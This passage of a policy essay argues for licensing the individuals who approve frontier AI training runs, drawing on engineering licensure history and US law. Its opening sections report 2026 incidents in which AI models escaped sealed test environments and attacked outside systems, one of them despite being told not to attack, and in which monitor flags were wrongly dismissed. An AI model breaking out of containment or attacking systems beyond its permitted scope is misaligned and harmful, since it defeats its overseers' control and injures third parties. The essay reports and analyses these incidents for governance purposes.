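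Supervised trials would have worked far better at the institute than at Irregular. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21 percent of its runs, so if runs were independent, ten closely supervised trials would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, but even five trials would probably have been enough. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. An authorizer could easily require a supervised trial whenever a new model arrives as a condition of approval.

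The dates suggest that the organizations also failed to warn each other quickly. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic identified its own incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, on July 24. On July 25, Mythos 5 began attacking real people from the institute's machines. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. Neither its announcement nor the institute's report mentions a warning between the two. A call on July 24 might have stopped the tests before they went wrong. Anthropic had good reason to spend a few days confirming what it had found, but the people who needed a warning apparently didn't get one in time, as happened with the engineer's warning about Davis-Besse. Licensing authorizers would help with this only if the regulator also had a quick way to alert all of them.

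Telling the model not to attack would not have been a safe substitute for closing the connection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident with simulated tools and added a section to the model's notes telling it not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers work for UK AISI, so they had an interest in finding fault with the model, though they shared transcripts with Anthropic and METR. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI accepts that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

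UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that several teams worked on improving how the institute makes decisions about risk. Staff must now justify internet access each time. This is close to what a license for authorizers would require, except that the institute itself decides who gives and who accepts the justification.

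### A sealed environment that failed

The July escape at OpenAI, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, is the hardest case for licensing. The models got out of an isolated environment through a software vulnerability that nobody knew about, so an authorizer could have checked every setting and found them all correct.

She might have limited the damage by insisting on live monitoring or a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. Such a trial could reveal an unknown flaw or miss it. Anthropic admits that before the summer it had relied largely on one layer of protection in its own tests, which suggests few people in her position would have asked for a second.

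The same document contains the most direct evidence on how well people do this kind of checking. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, and a person then reviews each flag. During a freeze of about a month in the spring of 2026, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. But in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for too long. Those reviewers knew the systems well and had the authority to reject environments. Anthropic does not say how often they were wrong, how many flags each of them had to judge, or whether anyone rechecked their decisions, so it is impossible to tell whether a license would have made them more careful.

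## Proposals to license AI staff, and the law they would need

Most published proposals for licensing frontier AI would license companies. The few that would license people cover engineers or users, so a license for the person who approves a training run would have to borrow from several of them.

### Licenses for companies

Besides the training and compute licenses described earlier, ControlAI wants a third license for anyone who builds an application on a licensed model. A commission modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission would issue all three, and company fees could fund it. A separate board could order a dangerous model shut down. Smith focuses on license conditions, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, testing the model at regular intervals during training, and monitoring it after release. Neither ControlAI nor Smith names a person inside the company who would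 be responsible for meeting these conditions. A regulator could punish the developer, but a manager who ignored a bad test result would have no personal duty to the regulator.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models. Ball prefers to regulate the firm as a whole because developers change their models almost weekly, and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date.

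Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the bodies would still depend on companies choosing to join, and people harmed by misuse would lose part of their claim against the developer. His argument for regulating the firm also applies to a personal license, which could cover every model the firm builds while the license holder keeps the job.

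### Texas and the software engineers

American states license engineers, and they have already tried to license software engineers. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers decided to license software engineering as a branch of engineering. Speed, in *What Do You Mean I Can’t Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, explained on the board's behalf that the law allowed only licensed engineers to offer engineering services or use an engineering title without restriction.

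The board asked the main computing societies to help it design an examination. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would do little for software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had drifted into promoting licenses. Some of the ACM's advisers had hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but its council worried that a license would falsely assure the public that engineers knew how to make software reliable.

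Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) reports the conclusions of an ACM task force they led on software that can endanger people. Every candidate for an engineering license had to pass a general examination that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Licensing bodies typically took three years to update an examination, which was too slow for computing. After legal challenges from failed candidates, they had also dropped every question that needed a human grader's judgment. Nobody had written down an agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software. So many people worked on any one system that the task force could not see whether the designers, the testers or the people who wrote the requirements should need a license.

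State law had already solved that last problem for roads and buildings. When a state agency must approve a design, only the engineer who authorizes it for submission needs a license, no matter how many people worked on it. An AI rule could likewise require a license only for the person who approves a training run. The lack of a body of knowledge is a much stronger objection, since AI developers have even less settled practice than programmers had in 2002. That objection is weakest for the parts of an exam that have definite answers.

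The task force's most damaging finding was that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company, so virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software would have needed no license. Engineers get licensed where someone requires a licensed engineer's signature. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers had a license, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers.

Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, two Rice University professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They had feared that it would freeze the computer science curriculum, but no student had even asked them about it. The professors had been skeptical of licensing from the start, but the later numbers support their conclusion.

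In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante expected at least ten states to require licenses for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably all of them within a few years. A national software engineering examination began in 2013. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, credits it to a group that included the society and the Texas board. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, or NCEES, counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings. In April 2017 only 15 people took the examination for the first time, while 317 took the one in chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

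IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that had helped develop the examination, said the general examination was one obstacle because many competent software engineers had not studied for it. Tim Miller, who ran examinations for NCEES, told NSPE that people have little reason to sit an examination if the state boards aren't regulating their profession.

A voluntary license for people who authorize AI training runs would probably fail in the same way, because they all work for companies and an exemption like the states' would excuse all of them. Section 107 avoids this problem because it applies to a utility's own employees.

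### Sharma's Hippocratic oath

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing people who build AI. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) traces harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She describes the hundreds of tools that developers produced during the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Researchers who reviewed these tools found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them and judged none ready for patients, though some hospitals were already using them.

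Sharma proposes requiring a license to build commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide which work needs a license, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who break them. Engineers would keep their licenses when they changed jobs. Sharma argues that licensing would let engineers refuse bad orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the rush would amount to malpractice. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing the parameters of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers publish them.

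Sharma's proposal for dealing with dispersed responsibility draws on a building disaster. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved a design change, assuming that somebody else would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the data to the safety tests.

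That rule was fair to the engineer because a simple calculation would have revealed the mistake. The change hung the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the ceiling, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. An authorizer has no such calculation for a new model, so a workable version of the rule would hold her responsible only for specified checks.

Sharma's exemption for research causes a bigger problem. She would not license people who explore AI in laboratories, whom she compares to doctors who study new treatments but do not practice medicine. Her license would cover a training run intended for a commercial product. But a company could plausibly claim that a model only its staff use, or a hacking test on an unreleased model, is research. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so the people who set up those tests might not have needed a license.

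Critics of licensing say that it keeps newcomers out without improving quality. Sharma replies that their evidence is thin, and that even the harshest critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the work for themselves. She would give the board as many members who don't practice AI engineering as members who do, and rely on the Federal Trade Commission to stop the board from shutting out competitors. Her claim about the evidence is the weak part of this reply, given the studies of other occupations described earlier. She argues more persuasively that licensing companies ties talent to the biggest firms, whereas an engineer with her own license can leave and start a competitor. Even so, licensing everyone who builds commercial AI would burden every start-up, which licensing only authorizers would not.

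Sharma also responds to the objection that AI lacks the settled standards a profession needs. She notes that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that a minimum standard is useful even if it is incomplete. Her example of how to write good standards is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which she says thousands of experts spent six years on. An AI standard that took that long would describe models that were no longer in use.

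A witness mentioned Chinmayi Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Congress does not appear to have acted on the idea.

### Choi on malpractice

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, explains in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021) that when a home inspector is sued for missing a serious defect, the jury asks whether the inspector took reasonable care. It may decide that the whole industry's usual practice is careless. When a patient sues a doctor, the jury may ask only whether the doctor followed practices that other doctors accept. Every American court to consider the question has refused to treat software developers like doctors. In the leading case, involving a Staten Island hospital, the judge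 listed what developers lacked, including a license and a system of discipline.

Choi thinks such lists mostly reflect old ideas about gentlemanly occupations. He would treat an occupation as a profession if its bad outcomes are inevitable and come from real uncertainty in the science, and if society cannot do without the work. He thinks software developers pass this test, with or without a license.

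Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is less sure about the people who train AI models. They use their own judgment mainly at the start, when they choose the learning algorithm, its settings and some of the data, and they often reuse other people's choices. Their methods may also converge, which could let experts agree on common standards, and society could still manage without AI. For the near term, he therefore prefers strict liability, which makes the people responsible for an AI system pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. Courts could later apply the malpractice standard to questions of judgment and ordinary negligence where experts agree. Rebecca Crootof, another law professor, agreed about strict liability in the near term in her review of the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work.

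Sharma argues that a profession should be created now because the AI field is immature, and some of the ACM's advisers made a similar argument about software engineering in 1999. The closest test of this idea was in Texas, where licensing software engineers did not make their field more mature. It was a poor test, though, because few engineers wanted a license.

Strict liability has the advantage that nobody needs to define good practice first. It fails when a disaster costs more than the company is worth, or when victims cannot show which model harmed them. It also does not settle who inside the company may stop a run. But a company that expected to pay for every accident would have more reason to listen to an authorizer who said no.

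The two camps disagree about how a license would affect its holder. Knight and Leveson warned that licensed software engineers would face malpractice suits, and that insurance cost people in some professions as much as $50,000 a year. They expected lawyers, insurers and jurors to decide what good engineering was. Sharma thinks malpractice law would protect license holders, because jurors would have to defer to the profession's customs. Knight and Leveson are probably closer to the truth for employees of AI companies. People harmed by a model usually sue the company, so a license could expose employees to lawsuits they don't face now, and their profession has few customs for a jury to defer to. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the license creates duties only to the regulator and that injured people should sue the company.

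### Licenses for users, and pledges

An "AI driver's licence" would require the people who use advanced AI systems to be licensed. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organizations would teach the course and issue the license, and governments would audit those organizations. Companies that offer the systems would have to check that their customers were licensed. The course might take five to twelve hours online, and the license might never expire.

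Requiring users to take an eight-hour course would do more about careless users than malicious ones, since somebody planning a crime can pass it. If 100 million people took the course, it would take them 800 million hours, or about 400,000 working years. Anyone who downloaded a published model could skip it. The reactor system requires licenses for the people who run the plant but not for those who use its electricity.

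An oath would cost less than a licensing system. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers, modeled on the one doctors take. It might influence some of the people who took it, but a pledge by itself has no examination and no board to punish people who break it. Choi also points out that courts give ethical codes little weight unless the law already treats the occupation as a profession.

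### What the law asks of individuals now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a personal qualification rule. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organization decides who is competent, and the Act requires no examination or license. The duty covers systems in use, so it does not apply to the person who launches a training run. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Separate duties for developers of the most capable models apply to the company rather than individual staff.

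California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they make sure staff follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation. The law's provisions on individuals mainly protect them, and its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The vetoed SB 1047 would have put more responsibility on individuals by requiring developers to make senior staff responsible for the safety protocol and requiring the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance.

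New York's legislature included a milder version in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but would have let them choose anyone they liked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The developer pays any penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

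The newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into outside systems
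- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to AI developers, are not among them.

The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

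Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The executives signed by name, including Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but none of them faces a legal penalty if his company misses a deadline. Mascellino and Stan mention no qualifications for the internal teams and no power for them to block a run. Still, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Each team will need a leader, and a regulator could start by licensing those six people.

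### A statute and an agency

A federal agency that created an authorizer's license without new legislation would risk having a court strike it down. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

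Section 107 clearly authorizes the NRC to license reactor operators, and does so in a few lines, but it works only because another part of the Atomic Energy Act bans running a reactor without a license. An AI statute would need its own ban. It could forbid large developers to start or substantially change a frontier run, connect a new model to the internet, or release a new model without a license holder's approval. It would also have to bar the company from punishing a license holder who refuses, which section 107 does not do.

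Congress would need to decide how the agency revokes a license. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem first, except in cases of willful misconduct or danger to the public. Fines would be harder to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury. A regulator that wanted to fine an authorizer for lying about a test would probably have to go to court.

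Smith considers three possible agencies for AI licensing. The Commerce Department has experience with testing AI and controlling chip exports. The Energy Department has the national laboratories, with their supercomputers and technical staff, and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. A new commission would lack these strengths, but it could concentrate on AI. The Energy Department also already screens people in sensitive weapons jobs, which would be an advantage in licensing individuals. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would also place its testing program in the Energy Department, but it covers companies and their models and would not license individuals.

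The staggered terms and bipartisan membership of ControlAI's commission are meant to make it more independent of the president. Such protection has weakened. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson four years before his term was due to end. An examiner whose superiors can lose their jobs over an unpopular decision may hesitate to suspend an authorizer at a company the White House favors.

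### Free speech and federal preemption

A developer could argue that the license restrains speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about limits on publishing encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's parameters. Launching a run on a cluster or opening a network connection looks much more like conduct, which the government can regulate more freely. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give professionals' speech less protection than other speech, but it left room for rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally.

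A license for launches and connections would therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a license to publish parameters. If Congress wanted to cover publication too, it would need narrow criteria, a short deadline for the regulator's decision and quick review by a judge, as the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). An authorizer's personal refusal to approve publication raises less constitutional difficulty, because a company may always decide not to publish, but the problem arises once the government requires the company to get her approval.

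Congress should also not copy the restriction on titles that Texas enforced. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that Oregon could not stop Mats Järlström, an electronics engineer, from calling himself an engineer. The state had fined him after he criticized the timing of its traffic lights. An AI statute does not need to control who calls herself an AI engineer, writes about AI or does research on small models.

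If a state licensed AI authorizers first, a later federal law on the subject could preempt the license. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down Illinois rules for licensing hazardous-waste workers because they overlapped with federal workplace safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, so it preempts nothing. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. A company could also claim that a state license burdens interstate commerce, though the Court made such claims harder to win in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states.

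If Congress created the license, it would need to say whether states could add their own requirements. Federal law leaves states no role in the radiation safety of reactors, and no state issues its own license for reactor operators. Developers would want the same arrangement for AI and might accept a federal license to get it.

### Work moving abroad

A developer could try to avoid a licensing requirement by training its models in another country, but US law can apply to American citizens and companies abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. An AI statute could similarly apply to American developers wherever their chips were, and to any American who approved a run. It would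 have to cover runs that began in the United States and continued abroad from a saved checkpoint, because copying a checkpoint is much easier than moving a cluster.

Foreign companies with foreign staff would remain outside the rules unless other governments adopted similar ones. The small cost of a license would give companies much less reason to move abroad than a refusal that delayed a launch for months, so the companies most likely to move would be those whose authorizers used their power to refuse.
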